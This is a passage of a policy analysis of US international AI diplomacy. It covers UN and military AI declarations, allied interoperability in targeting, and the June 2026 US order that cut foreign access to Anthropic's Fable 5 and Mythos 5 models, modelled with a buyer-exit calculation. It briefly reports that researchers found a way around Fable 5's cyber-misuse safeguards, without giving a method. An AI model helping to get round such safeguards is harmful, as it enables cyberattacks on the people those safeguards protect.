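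The statement is evidence against the idea that partners no longer want to work with the United States on AI, as is the declaration they signed in New Delhi, which left out regulation. The statement is less convincing as an answer to China, because China's representatives agreed to it too. If the consensus covered the whole G20, it included Brazil, Indonesia and Russia, which had signed the WAICO agreement in July. The subjects are also so broad that agreeing on them need not commit anyone to much.

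### How much power the UN has over AI

The administration's supporters can reply that Washington gave up nothing worth having. General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments. The scientific panel avoids giving policy advice, and the General Assembly has authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Several participants in a Brookings meeting after Geneva saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence how the world governs AI, but others found the discussion abstract and the next steps unclear. Guterres, the UN's most prominent advocate of AI rules, leaves office at the end of 2026.

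The distribution of computing power supports this reply. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power, so a UN rule that Washington refused to apply would cover at most the remaining quarter. The scientific panel's report, as Tanner and colleagues describe it, puts China's share at about 15 per cent, so China could not enforce a global rule alone either. In that sense, the American absence made it less likely that anyone at the UN would decide much, rather than giving China control there.

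Bodies without formal power can still gain influence. The UN's climate panel does not tell governments what to do, but negotiators have relied on its findings for decades. The AI panel could gain influence in the same way if governments use its definitions of risk in their own laws. Countries that take part from the start usually have more say over such definitions, but the United States has sent junior officials and voted no. It might notice this loss of influence only years later, if an American government decided it wanted international rules.

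### Members and rules

WAICO has plainly gained members, but it is harder to show that China has gained influence over rules. Wong and Fedasiuk concede that China's diplomacy may have been more performance than substance, though they think it could still improve the country's reputation. That would be a gain in soft power even if WAICO never wrote a rule.

Chinese rules would matter to other countries because they combine technical and political requirements. The rules govern what data developers may use to train a model, what the model may produce, and what reviews a company must complete before offering it to the public. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, has a safety test that covers "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty. A government that adopted this test could, perhaps unintentionally, check whether models repeat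 Beijing's views on China's borders.

The same academy used the UN telecommunications agency's July 2026 summit to launch an initiative for sharing ways of testing AI models, and invited organisations around the world to pool their resources. Chinese standards could spread through this sort of work, so it deserves more attention than the number of WAICO's members. Better evidence of that spread than an invitation would be a law, purchasing requirement or official test in another country that copied a Chinese one. WAICO cannot have produced any such evidence so far, since it was not yet operating in November.

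China's promise of access also has a weakness. Many foreign developers already use Chinese open-weight models, but WAICO's stated aim of widening access to AI does not oblige Chinese companies to keep releasing them. If Beijing stopped those companies from publishing their best models, or kept foreigners from using them, WAICO's members could keep running the versions they had downloaded but would have no right to newer ones. They would be better off than the foreign customers who lost Anthropic's models overnight in June 2026, but they would have the same reason not to depend on a single supplier.

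## Declarations on military AI and allied forces' ability to work together

Of America's treaty allies, only Brazil has clearly joined WAICO. The military version of the argument concerns the allies that would fight alongside American forces, increasingly with AI. Armed forces use AI to pick out possible targets, sort intelligence and recommend plans. For example, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare 2026) reported that American forces used a system called Maven to help identify targets in Iran in early 2026.

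Allies in a joint operation share data, targeting information and some of the legal responsibility for what they hit. If their governments adopt different rules on military AI, one ally's forces may be legally barred from using another's systems. These rules would bind armed forces rather than companies, so a government could accept them and still leave its AI industry unregulated.

### How a gap between rules could stop a joint strike

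Suppose American and European forces are defending the same coast. An American system analyses drone video and proposes twelve missile launchers as targets. An American officer looks at all twelve and approves the list. European aircraft are closest, so the operation's commander asks them to strike.

The European country's law says that a person must check each target separately, and that its forces must have a record of who did so, when and on what evidence. The American system records only that an officer approved the list. The officer may have done everything the European law requires, but the European pilots' commander can't show it. There are four ways out:

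- European officers repeat the checks. At four minutes each, this takes 48 minutes, and the launchers may have moved by then.
- American aircraft carry out the strike, although they are further away.
- The European government accepts a written American assurance that an officer checked every target, if its own law allows that.
- The two countries change the software before the operation so that it records each check.

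Changing the software is probably the cheapest solution, because only a record is missing. But it would not help if American forces let the system approve targets by itself, since there would be no human check to record. The problem is therefore more serious if allies differ in how much they leave to machines than if they differ only in record-keeping. An international declaration could narrow the first difference by getting governments to agree on what people must decide, but it would do little about record-keeping, which needs a detailed technical standard.

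### The American declaration of 2023

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023. The copy from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs states that military AI must comply with international law and that its use must be accountable, including through "a responsible human chain of command and control". Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reports that 47 states had endorsed the declaration by November 2023.

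The declaration is not legally binding. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* pointed out that it does not restrict which AI systems the endorsers may develop, and that China, Russia and Iran had not joined.

Washington has since suspended its work on the declaration, despite considerable support from like-minded states, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The administration's usual objection to international rules, that they lead to global governance, hardly applies here. The United States wrote the text, its main rivals stayed out, and the declaration didn't restrict what endorsers could build. The endorsements still stand, but the United States is no longer leading the group.

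### The summit in A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea, both American allies, started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each of the three summits so far has produced a non-binding document.

| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | more than 50 | endorsed | endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | more than 60 | endorsed | did not endorse |
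| A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 by July 2026 | did not endorse | did not endorse |

The figures for the first two summits come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) by RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. The figure for the third comes from the list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

The A Coruña text contains 20 principles. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, it affirms that people are responsible for AI-powered weapons and encourages clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing, and training for operators. It also encourages states to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security". The text's opening paragraph, in *REAIM Pathways to Action* from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, acknowledges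 that military AI can keep soldiers out of danger and help protect civilians.

These requirements are mild enough that a state could endorse the text without giving up any weapon. An expert commission set up through the REAIM process had made five main recommendations, and RSIS found that the text left out three of them: a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for discussion, and a network of experts.

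Even so, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it on the day. Several people at the summit told Reuters that some countries had hesitated because of tension between the United States and its European allies and uncertainty about the future of the relationship (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). China did not endorse the text either, though its delegate spoke in favour of prudence and "human-centered military artificial intelligence", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

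The summit's link to the UN may have contributed to the American refusal. Revista Española de Defensa (2026), the Spanish defence ministry's magazine, reported a formal call for the summit's conclusions to inform UN debates, and the administration rejects any UN role in governing AI. But Washington had already stepped back before the meeting. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* expected that, unlike at previous summits, the United States would not actively drive the discussions.

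Most American allies endorsed the text, though the United States did not. The Spanish list includes 24 of the United States' 31 NATO allies, along with Australia, Japan, South Korea and the Philippines. The other seven NATO allies are Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Poland and the Baltic states border Russia and depend heavily on American protection, so they had reason to avoid disagreeing publicly with Washington. But Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, endorsed the text.

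If the delegates were right about why some countries hesitated, those countries held back their signatures because allies were already quarrelling. RSIS attributes the strain to Trump's designs on Greenland, the war in Ukraine and the regulation of large technology companies. In the alliance argument, by contrast, the refusal of AI rules causes the quarrel. The hesitation also suggests that Washington kept some influence, since countries that had given up on the United States would not have needed to wait for it.

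The refusal may not be permanent. Horowitz and Kahn wrote in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the United States and China were increasingly detached from the summits, "at least for the moment". Horowitz worked on military AI policy at the Pentagon under President Biden. Just Security noted that the Trump administration has not rejected REAIM the way it has rejected UN governance of AI. Kenya will host the next summit in April 2027.

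### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly votes on disarmament resolutions first in committee and then in a full session. Every year since 2023, it has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The December 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, passed by 164 votes to 6. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots has covered the committee votes, most recently in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, on the 2026 resolution. The table compares the earlier votes with two from 2025 on related subjects, which the Arms Control Association covered in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

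| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Stop Killer Robots |
| Autonomous weapons, committee, 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Stop Killer Robots |
| Autonomous weapons, committee, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Stop Killer Robots |
| Autonomous weapons, full Assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | UN General Assembly |
| Military AI in general, committee, 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 | Arms Control Association |
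| AI in nuclear command, committee, 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 | Arms Control Association |

The United States broke with its allies over the resolution on military AI in general. It voted for a similar text in 2024 but against the 2025 resolution, joined only by Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. No NATO ally voted with it, and two of its allies, the Netherlands and South Korea, had sponsored the resolution. The American delegation said the text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

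The resolution's main practical effect was a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, where states exchanged views on military AI. The United States did not attend. Russia, which had also voted against the resolution, attended and argued against binding measures. China's delegates used the meeting to accuse the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies, according to Just Security. No American was there to answer, so the United States lost a little influence.

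The United States was less isolated on nuclear weapons. RSIS reported that every nuclear-armed state voted against the resolution or abstained, so Britain and France did not support it either.

Allies also disagreed with one another at the talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Belgium was the only NATO member among them. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without promising that it would be binding.

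Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. But Britain, France and Germany also resisted binding rules, according to BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a short summary of a Guardian report. If so, America's most powerful European allies are closer to its position than the vote on military AI suggests. Unlike Washington, though, they are willing to discuss the subject at the UN.

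### Civil rules that reach the armed forces

Laws on civil AI usually exempt defence. The EU's AI Act had to, because the EU has no authority over its members' armed forces. The Atlantic Council paper, which Deborah Cheverton wrote in early 2025, argues that such exemptions protect armed forces less than they expect, because soldiers and civilians use much of the same technology. It describes three ways in which civil rules could reach them:

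- Rules can change what is on the market. A military tool built on a general-purpose model, for instance, inherits whatever the developer did to that model to comply with civil law.
- Courts can interpret civil laws in ways that limit some security uses, such as domestic counterterrorism.
- Compliance and incompatible technical standards cost money, and suppliers may pass the cost on to defence ministries. Registering a civil model could also create a security risk if an enemy gained access to the register.

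The paper's most relevant point for allies is that rules on privacy or on moving data across borders could make it harder for their forces to share the data they need to develop and use AI together. Such rules could prevent two armies from combining their training data even if they agreed on how to use a targeting system.

This supports the general claim that differences between allies' rules can weaken them militarily. It gives less support to critics of American deregulation, because most of the harm the paper describes would come from having civil rules rather than from lacking them. An American official could cite it to argue that Europe should regulate less. The paper also discusses what might happen and does not document a case in which civil rules stopped allies from sharing a system. Its sponsor, Primer AI, sells AI to defence and intelligence customers, who have an interest in lighter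 rules.

The paper recommends that armed forces align their technical standards with civil ones as far as possible, partly so that allied systems work together. This is harder when the United States and Europe have different civil rules, regardless of whose are better.

### Standards and contracts that keep allies compatible

Armed forces have rarely depended on declarations to work together. For example, most NATO members have joined the 2008 treaty that bans cluster munitions, while the United States has not. The treaty explicitly allows its members to take part in joint operations with countries that haven't joined. Allies have therefore worked together despite a larger legal difference than any they now have over AI, although cluster munitions are easier to keep out of an operation than software used throughout it.

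NATO also has its own principles for responsible use of AI, set out in its first AI strategy, which it adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024. The six principles include lawfulness, human accountability and traceability (people can review how a system reached its result). The United States agreed to these principles along with its allies, so they still had a common text after its refusal in A Coruña.

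Other NATO bodies do the detailed work. The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began developing a certification standard in 2023 to check that new projects follow the principles. The NATO Standardization Office has long experience getting members to agree on technical specifications. In the example of the twelve launchers, a standard listing what every targeting system must record would remove the obstacle, whatever either country had signed.

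NATO decides by consensus among 32 members and cannot enforce its standards, but the Atlantic Council thinks members may comply anyway because they want their forces to be able to fight together. The board had not published its certification standard by early 2025, according to the Atlantic Council.

The United States makes separate arrangements with allies outside NATO, such as Japan and Australia. In a trial in England in April 2023, for instance, American, British and Australian forces exchanged AI models between their drones and retrained the models in flight.

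Allies' purchases are better evidence of military cooperation than their statements of principle. In March 2025, six weeks after the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, NATO bought a version of Maven for its military headquarters from the American company Palantir. The purchase shows that the refusal didn't stop allies from adopting an American system for one of the most sensitive tasks in war. It doesn't show that they approved of Trump's AI policy, because it was under way before he took office. Using the same software across allied headquarters also makes differences in record-keeping easier to fix, but it makes the allies more dependent on an American supplier.

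In public accounts of these disputes, Just Security, RSIS and Klare report diplomatic losses: missing signatures, an opposing vote, an empty seat in Geneva and a suspended American initiative. None of them reports that an ally cancelled an exercise, cut off data or refused to use an American system because of a disagreement over AI rules. The lack of such reports is weak evidence that none of this has happened, because a government that distrusted an ally's targeting data would have good reason to keep quiet about it. It might have its own officers recheck every target, and the only visible sign would be a slower operation.

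## The June 2026 order cutting foreign access to Anthropic's models

The earlier disputes were over texts, tariffs and what allies might be able to buy later. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from two American AI models they were already using. This gave allies a stronger reason to doubt the United States as a supplier than anything before it. But the order was a restriction rather than deregulation, and it came ten days after President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models.

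### Eighteen days without the models

Anthropic announced its first Mythos model on 7 April 2026. The company said the model was better than human experts at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and let only selected customers use it (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Under this programme, called Project Glasswing, organisations looked for flaws in their own systems to repair before attackers found them.

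On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to Bloomberg News' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans,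 but kept its other models running.

The government gave security reasons for the order. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an official said that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, and that Anthropic had declined to pause the release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details and that the reported weakness was minor. The company later said that several older models could do what the Amazon researchers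 had got Fable 5 to do, but it added a safeguard against the technique.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). All of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

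Americans and foreigners lost the same access for all but the last few of the 18 days, when some American organisations had a model that their allied counterparts did not. Some foreign bodies waited much longer. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, days before the order, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not start testing Mythos 5 until September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

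A feud between the administration and Anthropic makes it harder to generalize from the order to other American suppliers. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Rasser noted that some people would call the June order retaliation. Asked whether he saw Anthropic or its chief executive as a threat to national security, Trump told Axios (2026), "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe". If the order came out of that feud, foreign customers could avoid the problem by buying from another company. But OpenAI's foreign customers also had to wait, because that same month OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group, reportedly at the government's request.

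### The voluntary review

The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, published in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a way for the government to examine powerful models before their release. It works as follows:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
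3. The developer of such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model. A draft in May had allowed 90 days of review, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to the Washington lobbying firm BGR (2026). The order does not mention allies. It does not bar foreign organisations from being trusted partners, but it gives allied governments no say.

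The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design this framework, so it did not yet exist when Anthropic released Fable 5. Anthropic had let the government test the model beforehand under an older arrangement, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Britain's AI Security Institute had also tested the model's safeguards.

After June, the government's voluntary review of models became less voluntary in practice. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the executive order, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Developers may still refuse a review, but they have seen the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to a model three days after launch.

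### What allied governments said and did

On 14 June, while visiting Ireland before the G7 summit in Évian, France, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said that "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation", but that Canada and others would be at fault if they accepted it and did not diversify. At the summit he reportedly gave the other leaders a similar warning and compared the shutdown to the financial crisis of 2008, when he ran Canada's central bank. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that he spoke of "model risk", the danger of having critical systems depend on one provider. Carney was already trying to reduce Canada's dependence on the American market because of Trump's tariffs, and the order gave him another argument for doing so.

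Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called the cut-off "another wake-up call" for Europe (Kerry, *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, 2026). She also said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). She had used almost the same words in January 2025 about the Biden administration's chip rule. A Commission spokesman told Bertuzzi that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (*US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026).

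Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House to exempt Britain, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of this. An administration official called exempting any country, even a G7 ally, "completely illogical", according to a New York Post story reproduced in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026). The refusal was less hostile than it sounded. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials had originally wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models entirely, and that they expected to lift the restrictions for everyone at once. They later did so for Fable 5.

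Other allies also tried to regain access. G7 leaders discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). French President Macron looked for a way for Europeans to qualify, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Virkkunen raised the ban with the administration herself, and EU officials had another chance to discuss it on a visit to Washington in late June, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) noted that the EU had to negotiate with the American government rather than with Anthropic.

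Spending is harder to trace to the order. The clearest example is Macron's promise at the summit to increase funding for France's AI industry in case international cooperation broke down, according to an Associated Press report carried by the radio station WOKV. Commentators also linked the cut-off to programmes that predated it. The Commission had published its technological sovereignty package on 3 June, and Britain had already set up a £500 million fund for domestic AI developers. A Wired article cited by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that dozens of European governments, companies and other organisations were leaving American technology suppliers, or planning to, because they feared a "kill switch". Some of these moves also began before the order. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the European Parliament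 had already replaced Google with a French search engine, and that Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved some public bodies off Microsoft.

As with Poland and the chip caps, the allies first responded by asking for more American technology on better terms. They complained that someone else controlled a service they needed, and hardly any of them asked Washington for stricter AI rules. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, instead criticised his own country for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI.

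### Three former officials on the damage

Cameron Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary in 2013, wrote that the administration had "set fire to its own strategy" of exporting American AI. Within a few weeks, he wrote, it had gone from opposing all AI regulation to voluntary review, and then to shutting down the most advanced models. He argued that the United States needs trust to sell AI, and that Congress should earn it by passing a law that covers the review of frontier models, risk assessments, privacy and transparency.

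Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Matthew Ferren, formerly of the Defense Department, estimated that China's best models were three to eight months behind. He wanted Americans and their allies to use that time to repair as much software as possible with AI. American bases in Japan, for example, depend on local power, water and communications, so a Japanese utility that cannot use the best tools weakens American defences. By this reasoning, the order harmed the United States even if no ally ever changed supplier.

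Ferren also blamed Anthropic for some of the distrust. The day before the order, the company had apologised for limiting Fable 5's answers, without notice, to users suspected of trying to copy its technology. A foreign ministry might reasonably worry about a supplier that does this, whatever Washington's policy is.

Dean Ball's criticism is harder to dismiss as partisan, since he was an AI adviser in the second Trump administration. In an interview for Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, he said that the government's readiness to take America's best models away from all foreign users "arbitrarily and abruptly" showed that the strategy behind its AI export programme no longer mattered to decision-makers. He objected to how the government had used its power but, unlike Kerry, did not say in the interview that Congress should regulate AI companies more.

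### What happened after Snowden

Kerry compares the order to an episode he dealt with in office. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about American surveillance, including PRISM, a programme that collected data from American internet companies. President Obama reassured the public that PRISM did not apply to US citizens. As Kerry recalls, everyone else concluded that it applied to them, and Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, called for a European internet. He thinks the government made the same mistake with the June order, because it "brands allies as adversaries".

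Analysts at the time predicted large commercial losses. In August 2013 the think tank ITIF estimated that American cloud computing companies would lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years, assuming competitors took 10 to 20 per cent of their foreign market. James Staten of the research firm Forrester thought the cost to the wider industry could reach $180 billion. ITIF said in 2015 that the losses would probably far exceed its first estimate, but gave no new total.

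The American companies then took more of the European market. Synergy Research Group, which tracks cloud revenue, found that European providers' share of their home market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and stayed about there until 2025. By then Amazon, Microsoft and Google had around 70 per cent between them. Synergy's comparison starts four years after the leaks, so it misses their immediate effect, and American sales might have grown even faster without Snowden. But the forecasts assumed that European customers would leave American suppliers in large numbers, and over the following decade the market moved towards those suppliers instead.

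The lasting damage was legal. The EU's highest court twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States, and Kerry notes that a third arrangement is under review. This supports his point about distrust, but it is weak evidence that distrust makes customers leave.

How far the precedent of the 2013 Snowden disclosures applies to AI is debatable. The American cloud companies could answer fears about surveillance by opening data centres in Europe and publishing figures on the government requests they received. A data centre in Frankfurt would not have helped in June 2026, because the order covered foreigners wherever they were. PRISM also never interrupted anyone's service. And a company can often switch AI models within days, whereas moving its whole computing system to a new cloud provider may take years. These differences suggest that customers could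 leave faster than they did after 2013. However, the Snowden disclosures went on for months, while the cut-off ended in under three weeks, and Europe had few good alternatives in either case.

### When a buyer would leave

A simple calculation shows why the same order could drive one customer away and leave another unmoved. Let *q* be the chance in any year that Washington cuts off access, *L* the loss the buyer would suffer, and *A* the yearly advantage of the American model over the best alternative that Washington cannot switch off. A buyer that looks only at expected costs leaves when

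*q* × *L* > *A*

or, put another way, when *q* is greater than *A* ÷ *L*.

The figures below are invented. Each buyer gains €200,000 a year from using the American model, and the cut-off lasts about as long as the one in June.

| Buyer | Loss from one cut-off | Expected yearly loss if *q* is 10% | Leaves if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design firm | €90,000 | €9,000 | no possible value |
| Hospital | €4 million | €400,000 | 5% |
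| Defence ministry | €20 million | €2 million | 1% |

The design firm goes back to an older model for a few weeks and works more slowly. It would stay even if it expected a cut-off every year, since it would lose €90,000 and gain €200,000. A hospital that had built the model into its diagnosis and scheduling would have to postpone treatment, and it may need to repeat safety checks before using a substitute. For the ministry, the formula also leaves out timing. A cut-off is most likely during a quarrel with Washington or an international crisis, which may be when losing the model would hurt most.

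Before June many buyers seem to have treated *q* as zero. Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, told Fortune (2026) that a cut-off was a possibility "almost nobody took seriously until this weekend". If *q* is zero, no potential loss is large enough to make a buyer leave, but if it is even 2 per cent, the ministry in the example should leave.

Most firms probably resemble the design firm. Fortune cited research by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 43 per cent of organisations said cost and performance outweighed sovereignty concerns when they decided where to run AI. CUDO has a commercial interest in the subject, but the result is roughly what one would expect from the calculation.

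A buyer's third choice is to stay and keep a backup. Suppose the hospital pays €150,000 a year to keep an open-weight model ready on its own computers, which would reduce the loss from a cut-off to €400,000. With *q* at 10 per cent, it keeps its €200,000 advantage, pays €150,000 for the backup and expects to lose another €40,000, which leaves it €10,000 better off than if it left. Staying without a backup would make it €200,000 worse off than leaving. A hospital in this position therefore stays and keeps a backup, so the American supplier keeps its customer but loses some of its hold over it. Switching from Anthropic to OpenAI would not give the same protection. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, said in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* that customers would expect Washington to see security risks in future OpenAI and Google models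 as well, which was "a big advantage to open models".

The American advantage, *A*, can also shrink. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* noted reports that the most capable Chinese models could do most of what Fable 5 does. If a free alternative reduced the hospital's advantage from €200,000 to €50,000, the hospital would leave if the chance of a cut-off were above 1.25 per cent.

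The losses in June were probably small for most foreign users. Fable 5 had been available to the public for three days, too short a time for a hospital to depend on it. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, spoke of hospitals "piloting" the model. Cyber defenders who lost Mythos 5 may have been hurt more. For nearly everyone else, the order mattered because it changed their estimate of *q*.

### Different models for different countries

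Washington could also give allies access to American AI but keep the best models at home. *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026), an essay in Chicago Policy Review, a student-run journal at the University of Chicago, predicts that different countries will get different versions of the same American models. This system would rank countries by how capable a model they could get, whereas the 2025 chip rule ranked them by how many chips they could buy. Close allies such as Japan and Britain would negotiate for better versions and shorter delays, and others would get weaker models under closer monitoring.

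The essay compares this to arms exports, where the United States has sometimes kept its most advanced equipment and sold allies something slightly less capable. But a fighter aircraft stays much the same after delivery, whereas the company can weaken a model that runs on American servers, monitor its use or withdraw it at any time. An ally would therefore have to keep negotiating over what it had already bought.

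Some events since June look like the beginning of such a system, but they are thin evidence of a government policy. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first letting Britain's AI Security Institute test it, although similar American organisations had access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. ENISA, which began testing Mythos 5 that month, did not have 5.1 either. Press reports present withholding the model as Anthropic's own decision, and OpenAI had let the British institute test its GPT-6 Astra model before release.

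Weaker export versions would make buyers more likely to leave, unless the risk of a cut-off also fell. If the version sold to the hospital were worth only €60,000 a year more than the alternative, the hospital would leave once *q* passed 1.5 per cent, instead of 5 per cent. The essay's remedy is a written agreement with allies on what determines which version they get, when Washington may restrict it, and how Washington would protect them from sudden withdrawal. In return, allies would accept common security standards and limits on passing the technology to others. Such an agreement might reassure the countries at the top, but the reaction to the chip tiers suggests that those placed lower would resent the ranking even if it did them little harm.

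### Would a settled law have prevented it?

Kessler defended the administration's order to Congress, saying that it rested on the government's own evaluation of what could happen if the models spread and denying that it was based on a phone call from Amazon. The White House described the order as "a last resort", according to CEPA, while Anthropic said it had received a 90-minute ultimatum. Officials could also argue that speed mattered more than procedure, because if a hostile intelligence service had found a serious way around the safeguards, consultation would have given it weeks to exploit the flaw. The order did work in one sense, since Anthropic added a safeguard and agreed to cooperate more closely with the government.

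This is a reasonable case for having an emergency power, but a weaker one for how the department used it. Kessler confirmed that the letter had not gone through the review that the State, Defense and Energy departments give export licences. State Department officials would have been the most likely to ask about allies. Legal experts doubted that the department had the authority to send the letter at all. It was using a power under a 2018 law for the first time, and foreigners usually use AI models over the internet, without the models leaving the United States. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June. The public evidence of danger is also thin, although much of what is known about it comes from Anthropic. The company says that the government's own testing centre found both its old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

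Critics reply that a law made in advance would have avoided the sudden reversal. Kerry and Anthropic call for one, though Anthropic also has a commercial interest in clear limits on what the government can do to it. Rasser proposes a permanent agency to review the security of frontier models. It would have graded emergency powers, and the United States and its allies would eventually recognize each other's reviews. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the administration was making major policy in private letters to single companies. When a Republican asked Kessler about making rules, he said he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

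A law would have helped with the process, but it could not have ruled out a cut-off. Both governments had tested Fable 5, and the problem came to light after release. That could happen under any system of review, and most would include a power to withdraw a dangerous model. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict or recall a general-purpose model from the European market. A good law might have given Anthropic a fixed time to repair the fault while the model stayed available, but a law might also have allowed the same letter.

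Three separate choices caused the damage, and only one of them has much to do with a lack of rules:

- **The restriction** took the models away. It would have done so under a statute as well, and a government that had truly left AI companies alone would have caused no interruption at all.
- **The lack of rules beforehand** meant that nobody could tell what kind of flaw would trigger a cut-off, how long it would last or which company would be next. This is the part of the harm that spread from Anthropic to other American suppliers.
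- **Acting alone** meant that allies got no warning and no say. The administration needed no new law to telephone London, where a government institute had already tested Fable 5's safeguards.

The hospital in the earlier example shows how much the last two might matter. Suppose Washington kept the same power and used it just as often, but promised allied hospitals 30 days' notice, and that this was enough time to install a substitute and reduce the loss from €4 million to €500,000. The hospital would then leave only if the yearly chance of a cut-off rose above 40 per cent, compared with 5 per cent without notice.

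## Pax Silica and the draft letter telling countries to choose

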